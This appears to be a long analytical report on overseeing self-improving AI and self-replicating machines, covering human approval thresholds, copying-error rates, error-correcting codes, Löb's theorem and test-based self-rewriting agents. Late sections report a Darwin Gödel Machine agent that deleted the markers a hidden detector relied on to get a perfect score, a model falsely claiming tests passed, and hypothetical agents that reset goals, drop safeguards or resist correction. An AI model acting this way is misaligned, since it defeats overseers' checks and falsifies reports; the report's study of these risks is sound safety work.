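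People may also hand over the aim gradually. Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, asks in Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026) how anyone would know what counts as a "better" successor. He suggests that people might ask each new AI to refine the current definition. If they did, the staff could write the first definition and find, several generations later, that the latest model was working towards something rather different, even if each revision was small.

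Some designers intend the human share to shrink. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) describes a spectrum for its self-improving system, from a person at every decision point, through a person who controls only the schedule, to fully automatic operation. It recommends starting in the middle when the system enters a new field, then reducing human involvement as evidence builds up about what works. It calls human involvement "a waypoint on the path to autonomy". An inspector would therefore have to reassess the system's place on any scale regularly.

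### Whether a rule can still draw a line

Daniel O'Connell, co-founder of the AI testing firm EquiStamp, says in Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors* that "there's no single point" at which computers take over programming, only a growing number of places where they write all the code. He is probably right, but rules still need thresholds. A town may need a speed limit of 50 kilometres per hour even though nothing special happens to a car at that speed, because "don't drive too fast" is hard to enforce fairly.

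A gradual change can also have a sudden effect, as when Crawley and Tanaka's population of agents passes its critical size, or when each redesign starts to take less time than the one before. So even if self-design is a matter of degree, the risk may not rise evenly with it. The fourth view persuasively describes how people and machines share the work, but it gives little reassurance about machines that do nearly all of their own design.

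Of the five questions in the table, "who accepts the changes?" looks the most promising as a threshold. Accepting a change, such as by approving it in a company's code system or deciding to release a model, leaves a record. It is also the last chance to stop the change before it takes effect. A rule about acceptance would let researchers use AI as much as they like to propose and test ideas, which would address much of the worry in *Iron Makes Iron*.

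Applying the rule to the five systems reveals some problems, though. It would not cover the worm, which never changes, so copying would need separate rules. It would cover the student's agent, which accepts its own edits, unless it also set a minimum level of capability. It would also have to define "a change". Nobody approves each adjustment that ordinary training makes to a model's weights, so the rule, read literally, would count nearly every neural network as self-designing. A workable version might apply only when a new set of weights or a new scaffold goes into use. Lawmakers would have to decide explicitly which changes matter in order to choose that unit.

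Acceptance can also come too late to give people much influence. If a model tries a thousand versions of its successor and shows the staff only the best one, they can refuse it, but they may know very little about the 999 the model rejected or why it preferred this one. They have more control if they can also see the rejected versions, run their own tests and go back to the old version. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* recommends several such precautions, including tests on material the system has not seen and a way to undo changes.

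### Token human help

A rule with only two categories is easy to satisfy on paper. If a law borrowed the words "fully autonomously" from Anthropic's definition of recursive self-improvement, a company could avoid it by having an employee press a key before each training run. At the other extreme, a law covering any AI contribution to AI development would apply to practices that Thickstun says are years old. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) comes close to that breadth when it defines "recursive self-design" as AI-assisted modification of the mechanisms people use to build, evaluate and improve an AI system.

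Requiring a person to approve every change is better, but the approval can lose its meaning as the work speeds up. If AI agents submit 2,000 changes a day and ten reviewers each work eight hours, the reviewers have 2.4 minutes for each change. If the agents submit ten times as many changes and the company hires no more reviewers, they have about 14 seconds. The company still complies, because a person has approved every change. Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy at Tufts University, warns in Cybernews that engineers can become "rubber stamps" because they can't check AI agents' work in time.

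The company would also have a reason to keep the review short. *MetaRSI / RSI2* notes that a person doing its system's high-volume work would be "the binding constraint rather than a source of judgement". That is a fair reason to automate repetitive steps, but a manager could make the same argument against a safety review that delays a release.

It is hard to tell from the records whether reviewers really checked the changes they approved. If they accept 99% of changes, the changes may be very good or the reviewers may not be reading them. Cao suggests measuring how long engineers take to notice a problem and recognise how serious it is. An inspector could plant known faults among the changes and count how many the reviewers catch. If they caught 19 out of 20 one year and 4 out of 20 the next, their approval would be much less valuable, even though the company had followed the rule throughout.

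## Whether a fixed design stays fixed

A machine built to a fixed design needs no review of design changes, so its safety depends on whether the design stays the same over thousands or millions of copies. Ellery and Eiben think some divergence is inevitable as their lunar machines multiply. A change can cause trouble only if the copying process doesn't stop it and the altered machine still works well enough to reproduce.

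### How often a copy goes wrong

Suppose a machine's description is L bits long, and each bit has an independent chance R of coming out wrong when the machine copies it. The chance that one bit comes out right is 1 − R, so the chance that all of them do is (1 − R) multiplied by itself L times. When R is small, this is almost exactly

F = e^(−RL)

where F is the share of copies that are perfect. RL is the average number of errors per copy, so a description that is twice as long needs half the error rate to be equally safe.

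Ellery and Eiben say that space systems routinely achieve an error rate of 10⁻⁹ per bit, a tenth of the rate they give for human DNA. At that rate, copying a description of a billion bits (125 megabytes) produces one error on average (RL = 1), and only 37% of copies are perfect. In their lunar plan, the population triples 13 times, to 1,594,323 machines. If altered machines reproduced as well as the others, only about 1,300 of these would still have the original description.

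Ellery and Eiben would like an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵. At that rate, each copy has a one in a million chance of containing an error. The population requires about 1.6 million copies, so on average 1.6 of them would be faulty, and there is a 20% chance that none would be. The machines make two-thirds of the copies in the last generation, so most faulty machines would have no offspring before the programme ended. But if the first copy contained an error and still worked normally, a third of the final population would inherit it.

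They justify the target by multiplying 10⁻¹⁵ by a million machines to get 10⁻⁹, roughly the chance that a particular bit goes wrong somewhere in the population. They acknowledge that the right error rate depends on the length of the description, but their calculation leaves length out. If the description is a billion bits long, the expected number of errors across the population is about one.

### How error-correcting codes work

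A machine with an imperfect copier can still make nearly perfect copies if it finds and repairs the errors afterwards. The simplest method is to store the description three times and take a majority vote on each bit, but this triples the memory required. A *Hamming (7,4) code* needs less memory because it adds only three check bits to every four bits of data.

Number the positions in the block from 1 to 7. The check bits go in positions 1, 2 and 4, and the data go in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7. The machine sets the check bits so that each of these groups contains an even number of 1s:

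- positions 1, 3, 5 and 7
- positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
- positions 4, 5, 6 and 7

For example, the data 1011 become 0110011. Suppose the sixth bit flips during copying, giving 0110001. The first group still has an even number of 1s, but the groups that begin with positions 2 and 4 now each have an odd number. Adding 2 and 4 gives 6, so the machine flips the sixth bit back. The method finds any single error, even in a check bit, because every position belongs to a different combination of groups.

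The correction fails if two bits in the same block are wrong. If the sixth and seventh bits both flip, only the group beginning with position 1 is odd. The machine then "corrects" the first bit, which was right, and produces 1110000. This is a valid block, but it stands for 1000 instead of 1011. A more cautious approach is to use the code only to detect errors and throw away any copy that fails. The machine would then detect every case of one or two errors in a block, but it would have to copy the description again.

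Even the correcting version makes faulty copies rare. Without the code, 63% of copies would contain an error. A block of seven bits contains 21 possible pairs, so at an error rate of 10⁻⁹ the chance of two errors in a block is about 21 × 10⁻¹⁸. A billion bits of data fill 250 million blocks, so about one copy in 190 million would contain an uncorrected error, and the chance of one anywhere in the lunar population is under 1%. The code makes the description 75% longer.

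Designers can also put one code inside another. Ellery and Eiben describe a standard combination for spacecraft. A *convolutional code* adds check bits continuously along the data stream, doubling its length. A *Reed-Solomon code* groups the bits into eight-bit symbols and adds 32 check symbols to every 223 symbols of data. It can repair up to 16 wrong symbols in a block, however many bits are wrong in each. When the convolutional code fails, it tends to leave a short run of wrong bits, which may amount to only a few wrong symbols. Together the two codes make the description about 2.3 times as long. More layers could reduce the error rate as far as designers liked.

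The replicator also has to build the equipment that does the checking. This is a serious burden on the Moon, where Ellery and Eiben expect to make electronics from vacuum tubes because tubes are simpler to manufacture than chips. They calculate that a decoder for the convolutional code would need 514 artificial neurons, compared with two in their demonstration robot.

*The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) argues that good engineering can keep copying errors negligible on a galactic scale. It notes that the world's computers copy bits constantly and leave very few errors uncorrected. Self-copying probes would need to reproduce about 100 billion times to explore the galaxy. With the billion-bit description and a single Hamming code, some 500 of those copies would be faulty. The designers would need another layer of error correction,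 but the problem does not look impossible.

These calculations assume that errors are independent and that each one flips a bit. A worn reading head might damage many neighbouring bits at once. If it skipped a bit, every later bit would move up one place, and a Hamming code would check the wrong groups from there on. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) emphasises that a self-copying system in a noisy world should correct its own errors instead of relying on the world to do it. But the checking equipment can also fail. If a physical machine builds a defective decoder for its offspring, later copying errors in that line may go uncorrected.

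### Ellery and Eiben's lunar replicator

In a paper presented in 2019, Ellery and Eiben use codes as only one part of their plan. They start by sorting populations of machines by where production happens and whether the copies vary.

| | Central production | Distributed production |
|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | Conventional factory | Self-replicators that don't evolve |
| Varied copies | EvoSphere | Self-replicators that evolve |

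*EvoSphere*, an earlier proposal of Eiben's, lets robot designs evolve but allows only one production centre to build the robots. The digital designs of successful robots can combine freely to make new designs. Each new robot first learns to control its body in a nursery. If it then does its job properly, it joins the other robots and may have offspring. Operators can shut down the production centre, which stops all reproduction and therefore all evolution, though existing robots keep running.

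EvoSphere shows that people can control a population of robots without keeping its design fixed. A new design has no effect until the centre builds it, which is a physical version of a rule about who accepts changes. But the operators still have to recognise a dangerous robot before it leaves the nursery, and the robots must have no way to build others elsewhere.

For the Moon, Ellery and Eiben consider six safeguards:

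1. A central factory builds all the machines, so they can't copy themselves.
2. People on Earth supply the sodium and chlorine, which are scarce on the Moon. Without them the machines can't make magnets for their motors.
3. A central depot at the lunar south pole supplies tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium from asteroid metal.
4. Engineers set the weights of each machine's neural network in advance, so it can't learn while it works.
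5. The machines can receive messages but can't send them to one another, so they can't pool their computing power.
6. Error-correcting codes protect the description.

The first three limit copying and would still work if the design changed, as long as the altered machines needed the same materials. The other three limit changes to the design. Ellery and Eiben reject the central factory as impractical because it gives up exponential growth, the main attraction of self-copying machines. They rely mostly on the two supply controls and the codes, though the supply controls also have drawbacks. The depots become bottlenecks as the population grows, and withholding salt wouldn't work on Mars.

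Keeping the neural network's weights fixed is difficult because the network would be an analogue circuit that the machine prints for its offspring, and no two printed circuits are exactly alike. Each one would need small adjustments to behave as intended. Ellery and Eiben admit that this puts them in a "quandary". Letting a machine adjust its weights gives it some means of learning, but without those adjustments it may behave differently from its parent even though their descriptions are identical.

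They also suggest a counter that stops a line of machines after a certain number of generations, just as most human cells can divide only a limited number of times. The machine would keep several copies of the counter and take a majority vote. Ellery (2022) returned to this way of limiting replication in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*.

An error that breaks the counter matters much more than other errors. An error that makes a machine slightly slower or heavier gives its descendants no advantage. But suppose the counter stops normal machines after 13 generations, and one machine's counter is broken. Only that machine's descendants would still be multiplying, and after another 13 generations there could be 1.6 million of them. The counter therefore needs stronger protection than most of the description.

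Ellery and Eiben consider several descriptions of a machine whose evolution engineers have suppressed, including "we have slowed evolution rather than halted it". This description follows from the formula, because F is below 1 whenever R is above zero, so a copying error will eventually get through. But slowing evolution may be enough. If the chance of an altered copy during the whole programme is under 1%, the operators may reasonably worry more about other things.

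Ellery and Eiben also consider whether designers could let the machines learn or evolve in directions that people choose. They are sceptical, and argue that partial control is more dangerous than no control because it gives people an illusion of control. This is too strong as a general rule. A switch that works 99 times out of 100 is better than no switch if its operators know it sometimes fails, and error-correcting codes are a form of partial control. The warning is more convincing for steered evolution, because engineers can estimate how often a code will fail, but nobody knows how to do this for a population that keeps finding new ways to reproduce.

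### Whether altered copies work and spread

A faulty copy is harmless if it can't run. Drexler expects that most won't, because ordinary machines break when their parts change one at a time. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) similarly thought that almost any random change to a real computer's machine code would stop the program from working, and that viruses and worms could copy themselves but not evolve.

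Tierra, Ray's platform for evolving programs, uses a language he designed to tolerate mutations. It has only 32 instructions, and none of them contains a number that a mutation could change to something absurd. A program finds another piece of code by searching for a matching pattern instead of going to an exact address. Ray ran the programs on a simulated computer, partly so that none of them could escape and run on a real one.

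In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray describes starting with one program of 80 instructions that could only copy itself. He usually set the copying error rate at one flipped bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions. At that rate, 92% to 97% of the first program's copies would be free of copying errors, but the rest were enough for evolution.

One of these errors changed a single bit in instruction 42. The altered program read a marker in its middle as the marker at its end, so it copied only its first 45 instructions. The shortened offspring lacked the code for copying and had to use a neighbour's, which made it a parasite. Tierra soon filled with parasites. Resistant programs evolved, followed by parasites that could get past the resistance. Some programs took over a parasite's processor and used it to copy themselves.

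The shortened program couldn't reproduce on its own, so an engineer who tested it by itself would have classed it as a harmless failure. Tests of altered copies therefore need to include normal machines that the copies could exploit.

Ray designed his language for evolution, so Tierra provides little evidence of how common the ability to evolve is among replicators in general. In *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015) investigated this using Avida, a similar platform. They generated three billion random programs, a billion at each of three lengths, and found 170 that could make copies that could also reproduce. They then let each of the 170 evolve for 1,000 generations in populations of 3,600, repeating the experiment ten times.

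Most of the 170 programs more than doubled their reproduction speed. About 3% did not, and the paper calls these evolutionarily "sterile". In a longer experiment, each of the 58 medium-length programs evolved a new ability in at least one of its ten runs. The abilities were simple logical operations, which the experimenters rewarded with faster reproduction.

The experiment also included Avida's usual starting program, which a person had written. It evolved new abilities in only one run out of ten, fewer than any of the random programs. This fits Yudkowsky's argument that human designs tend to be harder to evolve than evolved ones, but the experiment included only one human-written program, and that program did still evolve.

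Ellery and Eiben cite this study to support the idea that engineers might design a replicator in which every mutation is fatal. The sterile programs are weak evidence for that. In the study, a program counts as sterile if it fails to double its speed in 1,000 generations. Many of its altered copies might still work, and a safety engineer would consider even a slightly altered machine that reproduces at the old speed a failure.

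### Variation without random errors

Error-correcting codes deal with random errors, but a design can also change without them. The medium and long programs that LaBar and colleagues found made inexact copies even when the experimenters turned off all random mutation, because the programs' own copying method gave the same wrong result every time. In a follow-up study, *Evolvability Tradeoffs in Emergent Digital Replicators* (2015), LaBar, Hintze and Adami kept the length of the programs fixed and found 75 replicators, of which only 22 copied themselves exactly. The other 53 produced altered offspring that could still reproduce, and their descendants eventually included exact copiers.

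*Evoloops* are a stronger example, because nothing in their world is random. *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (Sayama and Nehaniv, 2024) traces them back to loops that Christopher Langton designed in 1984. Langton's loops exist on a grid where each cell changes state according to fixed rules about its neighbours. Instructions circulate around each loop and cause it to build an identical copy.

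Sayama changed the rules in 1999 so that loops could die and free up space, and could often survive collisions with each other. A collision can alter the instructions inside a loop, which then passes the change on to its descendants. Loops that reproduce faster leave more descendants. Running the system twice from the same starting pattern produces exactly the same evolution.

Ray saw something similar in Tierra. Once parasites were common, evolution could continue without flipped bits or faulty instructions, because the parasites copied inaccurately and moved pieces of code between programs. A Hamming code might not detect such a mixture. It checks each block of seven bits separately, so a description made of intact blocks from two different machines would pass. A checksum of the whole description would almost certainly detect the change.

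Some inherited changes don't involve the description. Freitas and Merkle quote an example from Chris Phoenix, in which a robot arm has a construction error that the arms it builds are likely to share. They also quote Yudkowsky, who compares this to a prion, a misfolded protein that makes other proteins misfold without any change in the DNA. His example is a defective lever arm that still works but reliably causes the same defect in every lever arm it helps make. The defect would pass from parent to offspring even if every checksum were correct.

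Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, uses a simple model to show where such defects might lead. Each generation of machines keeps a fraction q of its parents' ability to function, so after n generations it has

S(n) = qⁿ

of the original ability. Reproduction gets slower as S falls, and stops when S reaches a critical level. If q is 0.95 and the critical level is 0.1, the line dies out after 45 generations. By the thirteenth, the machines would have about half their original ability and take about twice as long to reproduce.

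The model assumes that quality falls in every generation, so it isn't evidence that this would happen in practice. Kowald accepts that engineers could avoid the decline by making the machines accurate enough, as living cells do. He argues that they wouldn't, because less accurate machines are simpler and reproduce faster, and because nobody now alive benefits from the hundredth generation of a space probe. Engineers would have the same temptation to accept less accuracy on the Moon, where the machines have to last for only 13 generations.

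Steady decay would at least end the population. Yudkowsky's lever arm is more worrying because it keeps working. To catch such defects, a machine could measure every new part against a standard. But if it made its own measuring tools, an error in a tool would also pass to the next generation. It would be safer for people to make and supply the standard, but they would then have one more part to deliver.

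### How to test a real design

These simulations show that a system can evolve without random copying errors, and that selection can work without a designer choosing which changes to favour. They are much weaker evidence about machines made of metal. Programs in Tierra and Avida reproduce quickly in a world made for them, and they never have to mine ore or replace a worn bearing. Sayama also had to change Langton's rules before the loops could evolve, which suggests that copying alone often isn't enough for evolution.

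Physical replicators provide little evidence either way. *More Recent Developments* reports that most of them make exact copies, and need so much time and such special surroundings that significant evolution is still far off. *Mechanical Self-replication* (2024), which describes a mechanical replicator that has not been built, predicts that flipping one bit of its instructions would usually have little effect, because only the position and direction of the active parts matter. Adding or deleting a bit, however, would have profound effects. If that is right, Drexler can't assume that every small error in a machine's description will be fatal.

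What matters is the share of altered descriptions, v, that produce a machine able to reproduce and pass on the change. If a population makes N copies, the expected number of new working variants is about

N × (1 − F) × v

For the lunar population with no error correction, N × (1 − F) is about a million. Even if only one altered description in a million worked (v = 10⁻⁶), the operators should expect about one new variant. At an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ and the same v, the chance of a new variant is less than two in a million. Accurate copying and brittle design multiply each other's effect, so a designer who can't be sure of either should want both.

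Engineers could estimate v for a particular design. Yudkowsky, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, asks whether anyone has audited a replicator's design against the mutations it is likely to suffer. An audit might make three million random changes to the description, one at a time, and simulate each resulting machine. If none could reproduce, the engineers could be 95% confident that v was below about one in a million for changes of that kind. They would need to include missing and repeated bits as well as flipped ones, test altered machines alongside normal ones because of Ray's parasites, and give some simulated machines defective tools.

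The result would be only as reliable as the simulation. A stronger test would run a real population in a closed building for many more generations than the machines would have in use, with error correction switched off and copying errors made more frequent. If every altered line died out, that would be good evidence that the design stays fixed in similar surroundings. If one spread, the engineers would learn which part of the description needs more protection. Nobody can run this test yet, because it needs a physical machine that can copy itself for dozens of generations without help.

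## Whether safeguards survive when a system rewrites itself

Researchers already run programs that rewrite themselves. If such a program can edit its own safeguards, whether they survive depends on which changes it keeps. In theory, a program could make a change only after proving that the change is good, but existing systems run tests instead.

### Proof before every change

The Gödel machine is the best-known design that requires proof before a system rewrites itself. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) describes a computer that starts with two programs. One is a problem solver, which can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other is a proof searcher, which looks for improvements to the whole system, including itself.

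The proof searcher works from axioms that describe how each instruction changes the computer's memory, what the designers know about the surroundings, and the machine's initial software. The axioms also define a *utility function*, a formula for what the machine should achieve, such as the expected total reward over its remaining lifetime. The software can contain a description of itself without circularity because a program can print its own text, much as von Neumann's machine can copy its own description.

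The machine then changes itself as follows:

1. The searcher writes a candidate program that would rewrite some or all of the current software.
2. It tries to prove that utility(switch now) > utility(keep searching). It can extend a proof only with axioms, valid inferences from earlier lines and readings of the machine's own memory.
3. If it finds a proof in time, a checking routine hands control to the candidate. No other instruction can do this.
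4. The candidate may rewrite everything, including the proof searcher, except for a few parts that the hardware reserves, such as the clock.

The option to keep searching includes the chance of finding a better candidate later, so a proof shows that switching now beats waiting. Schmidhuber therefore calls each change globally optimal, assuming that the axioms don't contradict each other.

This arrangement is cautious because the machine stays as it is when it can't find a proof. But the proof protects only what the utility function includes. Suppose a warehouse robot has a routine that stops its motors when a person comes near, but its utility function counts only the parcels it moves. The robot could validly prove that deleting the routine would move more parcels. If the function also subtracted a large amount for each injury, the proof would probably fail, unless an axiom wrongly stated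 that people never enter the warehouse.

Schmidhuber also describes a looser version, in which the machine needs to prove only that a change won't make things worse. If the utility function doesn't value a safeguard, this version could delete it even if it takes no time or memory. The stricter version wouldn't delete that safeguard, because doing so would improve nothing, but most real safeguards take some time or memory, so it could delete those.

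The larger practical problem is that useful proofs are hard to find. Gödel showed that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must ignore some real improvements. It is also hard to prove that an ordinary engineering change will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a new testing tool for a coding agent, which might help the agent in one setup and confuse it in another.

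### Why a system can't simply trust its successor's proofs

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a further difficulty in their 2013 paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. An agent "tiles" if it can build a similar or better agent, which can build another, and so on. The problem, according to LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, is how the original agent can trust the later ones to keep similar goals.

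Suppose a parent machine takes an action only after proving, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. Before building a cleverer successor that follows the same rule and also uses T, the parent must prove that the successor's actions will be safe. It can't list all of those actions, so it needs a general argument that the successor will do only what T proves safe and that whatever T proves is true. But the parent can't establish that whatever T proves is true.

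The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "T proves P". Löb's theorem states that if T proves □P → P ("if T proves P, then P is true"), then T already proves P. The proof is short:

1. T can express a sentence S that means "if T proves S, then P", or S ↔ (□S → P).
2. Suppose that T proves S. Then T proves □S → P. T can also verify that it has proved S, so it proves □S as well. Putting these together, T proves P.
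3. T can carry out step 2 itself, which gives □S → □P. By assumption it also proves □P → P, so it proves □S → P. But that is S.
4. T has therefore proved S, so it also proves □S. Together with □S → P, this gives P.

So T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only if it can already prove P. If T could prove this for every statement, it could prove every statement, including the false ones. The parent therefore can't approve the successor's reasoning in general. It could check each of the successor's actions itself, but then a cleverer successor would be of little use.

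The parent could also give its successor a weaker formal system, one that the parent's own system, T, can prove sound. The successor would then have to give its own successor a still weaker one. If the parent started 100 levels up, the line would run out of levels after 100 generations. This is similar to the limit set by a generation counter in a lunar machine, but here the limit is unwanted.

Löb's theorem implies only that this way of certifying successors fails, not that the successors are unsafe. People trust their future selves without proving that their own reasoning is sound, and an AI system could reason about probabilities instead of demanding certainty. That seems a good answer for a system that rewrites itself a few dozen times. It is weaker for one that does so a billion times, because a one-in-a-billion chance of a serious flaw at each step would lead to one such flaw on average.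 Another answer is to prevent the system from rewriting its proof checker. People would then have to trust the checker, but the system wouldn't have to prove that its own logic is sound.

### When an agent would change its own goal

Even an agent that could predict its successor perfectly might want to change its own goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows that whether it would depends on how it evaluates the future. The paper compares three idealised agents that can change anything about themselves at any time.

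| Agent | Goal it uses to judge the future | Behaviour it expects after a change | Effect on self-modification | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have then | Present or changed, with the same result | Encourages it | It cares only about surviving |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | The same as now | Makes no difference | It damages itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its present goal | Whatever the change would cause | Discourages harmful changes | It resists correction |

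One example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command to reset its goal, so that every situation gets the top score of 1. Suppose the agent counts each later move at 90% of the one before, so a steady score of s per move is worth 10s in total. Honest play earns an average of 0.5 per move, or 5 in total. If the agent reset its goal, it would stop trying to win and would earn only 0.1 per move by the original scoring, or 1 in total.

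The hedonistic agent compares 10 for resetting its goal with 5 for playing on, so it types the command. The ignorant agent expects to play the same way whatever it types, so it calculates 5 either way and may or may not type the command. The realistic agent compares 1 for resetting its goal with 5 for playing on, so it leaves its goal alone.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent, which predicts the effects of changing itself and judges them by its current goal, will never change itself into one that acts worse by that goal if it starts out acting optimally. This makes precise the idea that a capable system would protect its own goal. But capability isn't enough, because a hedonistic agent, which judges the future by whatever goal it will have then, would still rewrite its goal even with perfect foresight.

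The proof assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do, which real systems usually don't. It also leaves some safeguards unprotected, because an agent can remove them while staying faithful to its present goal. For example, designers may want an agent to try unfamiliar actions occasionally so that it doesn't keep mistaken beliefs about the world. Such experiments usually lower the score the agent expects, so a realistic agent might remove the rule that requires them. Similarly, an agent meant to learn its goal gradually might turn off the learning.

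The theorem also doesn't stop the agent from tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened. The agent would still have the same goal, but it would be judging its success by false information.

### Replacing proof with tests

Language models made it practical to propose a change, try it and measure the result. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023) is an early example. An "improver" is a program that takes a scoring function, another program and a language model, and returns a better version of the program. STOP gives the improver its own code to improve:

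Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

Here Iₜ is the improver after t rounds, L is the language model, and û is the scoring function, which rates an improver by how much it improves other programs. STOP rewrites the scaffold but uses the same language model in every round. The improver found fewer substantial improvements when it was given an English description of the scoring function instead of the source code.

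The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps the Gödel machine's aim of rewriting its own code but replaces proofs with benchmark scores. It starts with one coding agent that has tools for running commands and editing files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and those with few offspring. The parent examines its own test logs, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The new agent then tries 10 programming tasks, and more if it does well. Any agent that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent, because it may lead to better agents later.

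The agents could change their tools, their prompts and the order in which they worked, but not the language model's weights, the rules for choosing parents, the benchmark or the *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limited what they could reach.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents' changes included finer editing tools and a step that made several attempts and picked the best. When the first agent did all the rewriting, progress slowed sooner, which suggests that improving the rewriter helped. The gains also carried over to a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which went from 19.0% with the original scaffold to 59.5% with the evolved one.

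Zhang and colleagues found no harmful behaviour in the agents, but their main experiments didn't measure whether any particular safeguard survived. A side experiment came closer to testing this. The language model sometimes wrote that it had used a tool and that all the tests had passed when it hadn't run anything, so the researchers asked the system to fix the problem. They had the agent's code record a special marker whenever it really used a tool. If the marker appeared in the model's ordinary text, the model was imitating a tool call, and a hidden detector lowered the agent's score.

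One agent actually reduced the problem and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it still had the problem. It had removed the markers that the detector looked for, despite an instruction not to change them, so the detector found nothing. The agent could not see or edit the detector, but it could edit the records the detector relied on.

This case shows that a self-rewriting system can disable a check and get a better score for doing so. It doesn't show that the agent meant to cheat, and because it is a single case from a run of 150 rounds, scored on only three tasks, it doesn't show how often such changes happen. Zhang and colleagues saw this kind of gaming more often when agents could read the detector's code, but seeing the scoring code helped STOP find improvements. Designers may therefore have to give up some performance to make a measure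 harder to game.

### Systems that change more of themselves

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces research from systems that rely on proofs, to systems that rely on tests, to systems that can edit their own method of improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine used a fixed procedure to turn test results into a suggestion for the next change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes that procedure part of the code the agent can rewrite.

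The agents in Zhang and colleagues' experiments gave themselves a lasting memory and a way to track their performance. They did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine on Polyglot, and also improved at reviewing research papers and designing rewards for robots. After practising on those two tasks, they were better at producing agents that graded Olympiad mathematics, which suggests that they had learned something general about how to improve agents. The language model and the evaluation stayed fixed, as did the method for choosing which agents to modify in the main experiments. Zhang and colleagues don't claim to have shown improvement that speeds itself up.

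Other systems differ in when improvements take effect or in how they choose among them. Ren and colleagues describe Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a task, so an inspector who tested it only between tasks would miss changes it had already used. They also describe the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which estimates how productive an agent's whole line of descendants will be. If a safeguard slowed every descendant, this kind of estimate might penalize the safeguard more than a test of one agent would.

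In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) let AI agents retrain a model's weights. The model was a Nemotron with 30 billion *parameters*, the adjustable numbers that include its weights, and the researchers entered the results in a public competition on logic puzzles. In each of the four rounds, one agent ran the standard training recipe for comparison, while seven others changed the data or the training method, ran the training and reported what happened. Another agent then rewrote the search plan for the next round. People prepared the starting point but did not intervene after that.

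Every round began from the same model and the same checked code, which no agent could overwrite. The agent that wrote the plan had to follow a "constitution", a set of standing rules that it could read but not edit. One rule made the competition's leaderboard the final test of whether a change had worked. The plan, including the threshold for accepting an improvement, could be revised.

| Round | Internal test | Public leaderboard |
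|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The best human entry scored 0.87, and the system came eighth out of roughly 4,000. In round 3, the agents raised the internal score sharply, mostly by training on equation puzzles, but the leaderboard score hardly changed. The system then stopped trying to maximise the internal score. In round 4, it looked for, and found, changes that might lower that score while raising the leaderboard score.

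Shi and colleagues consider this change of strategy their most important result. It is hopeful for safety because the system detected that its own measure had become misleading. But it could do so only by comparing that measure with a second one, the leaderboard. The leaderboard guided every round, so it could eventually become misleading in the same way, and the competition had no third measure to reveal that.

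The evidence is also thin, because it comes from one campaign with one base model and one benchmark. The last two rounds each added only 0.01, the smallest difference the published scores can show. This also isn't recursive self-improvement in the strict sense, because the agents worked on a separate model and the improved model doesn't take over the research in the next round. Shi and colleagues also ran the system on models with 120 billion and 550 billion parameters, but had no human results for comparison.

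*EvoMaster* (2026) describes a smaller example, in which an agent had 50 steps to improve a four-billion-parameter model on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test. Before training, the agent read the code that would mark the answers. Its first attempt scored zero, so it changed the format of the training examples, and the final model scored 30.13%, with a standard error of 2.17 points. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so much of the recovery from zero may have come from answering in the right format. Using the marking code to get the format right is legitimate, so letting an agent read its evaluator isn't always a mistake.

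### An evaluator outside the system's reach

The obvious response is to let the system rewrite anything except its evaluator, which it can't edit. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving the Darwin Gödel Machine an unmodifiable part that could evaluate the rest and halt it.

This does solve some problems. An agent can't give itself full marks by editing the scoring formula, as the hedonistic chess player does. Scores from different rounds remain comparable because every version is scored on the same test. If the evaluator also controls which version runs and keeps the old ones, people can reject a bad version and restore an earlier one. This arrangement also eases the difficulty with Löb's theorem, since the system no longer has to verify its own successors.

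The missing markers show that when a system produces the evidence an evaluator relies on, it can change what the evaluator sees. The remedy is to collect evidence outside the system as well. In that experiment, the sandbox could have recorded every command that ran, and the evaluator could have compared this record with what the agent's text claimed. The agent could still have behaved badly in ways the record didn't cover, but it couldn't have erased the record by editing its own code.

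Even with honest evidence, an imperfect measure becomes less trustworthy when a system uses it to choose among many versions of itself. Suppose each version's score is its true quality plus an independent random error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. The version with the highest score is probably both good and lucky, and on average half of its lead over a typical version is luck. The top scorer among 100 versions appears about 3.5 standard deviations of true quality better than average, but is really about 1.8 better. With 10,000 versions, the figures are 5.4 and 2.7. Searching more versions finds a better one, but its score overstates its quality by more.

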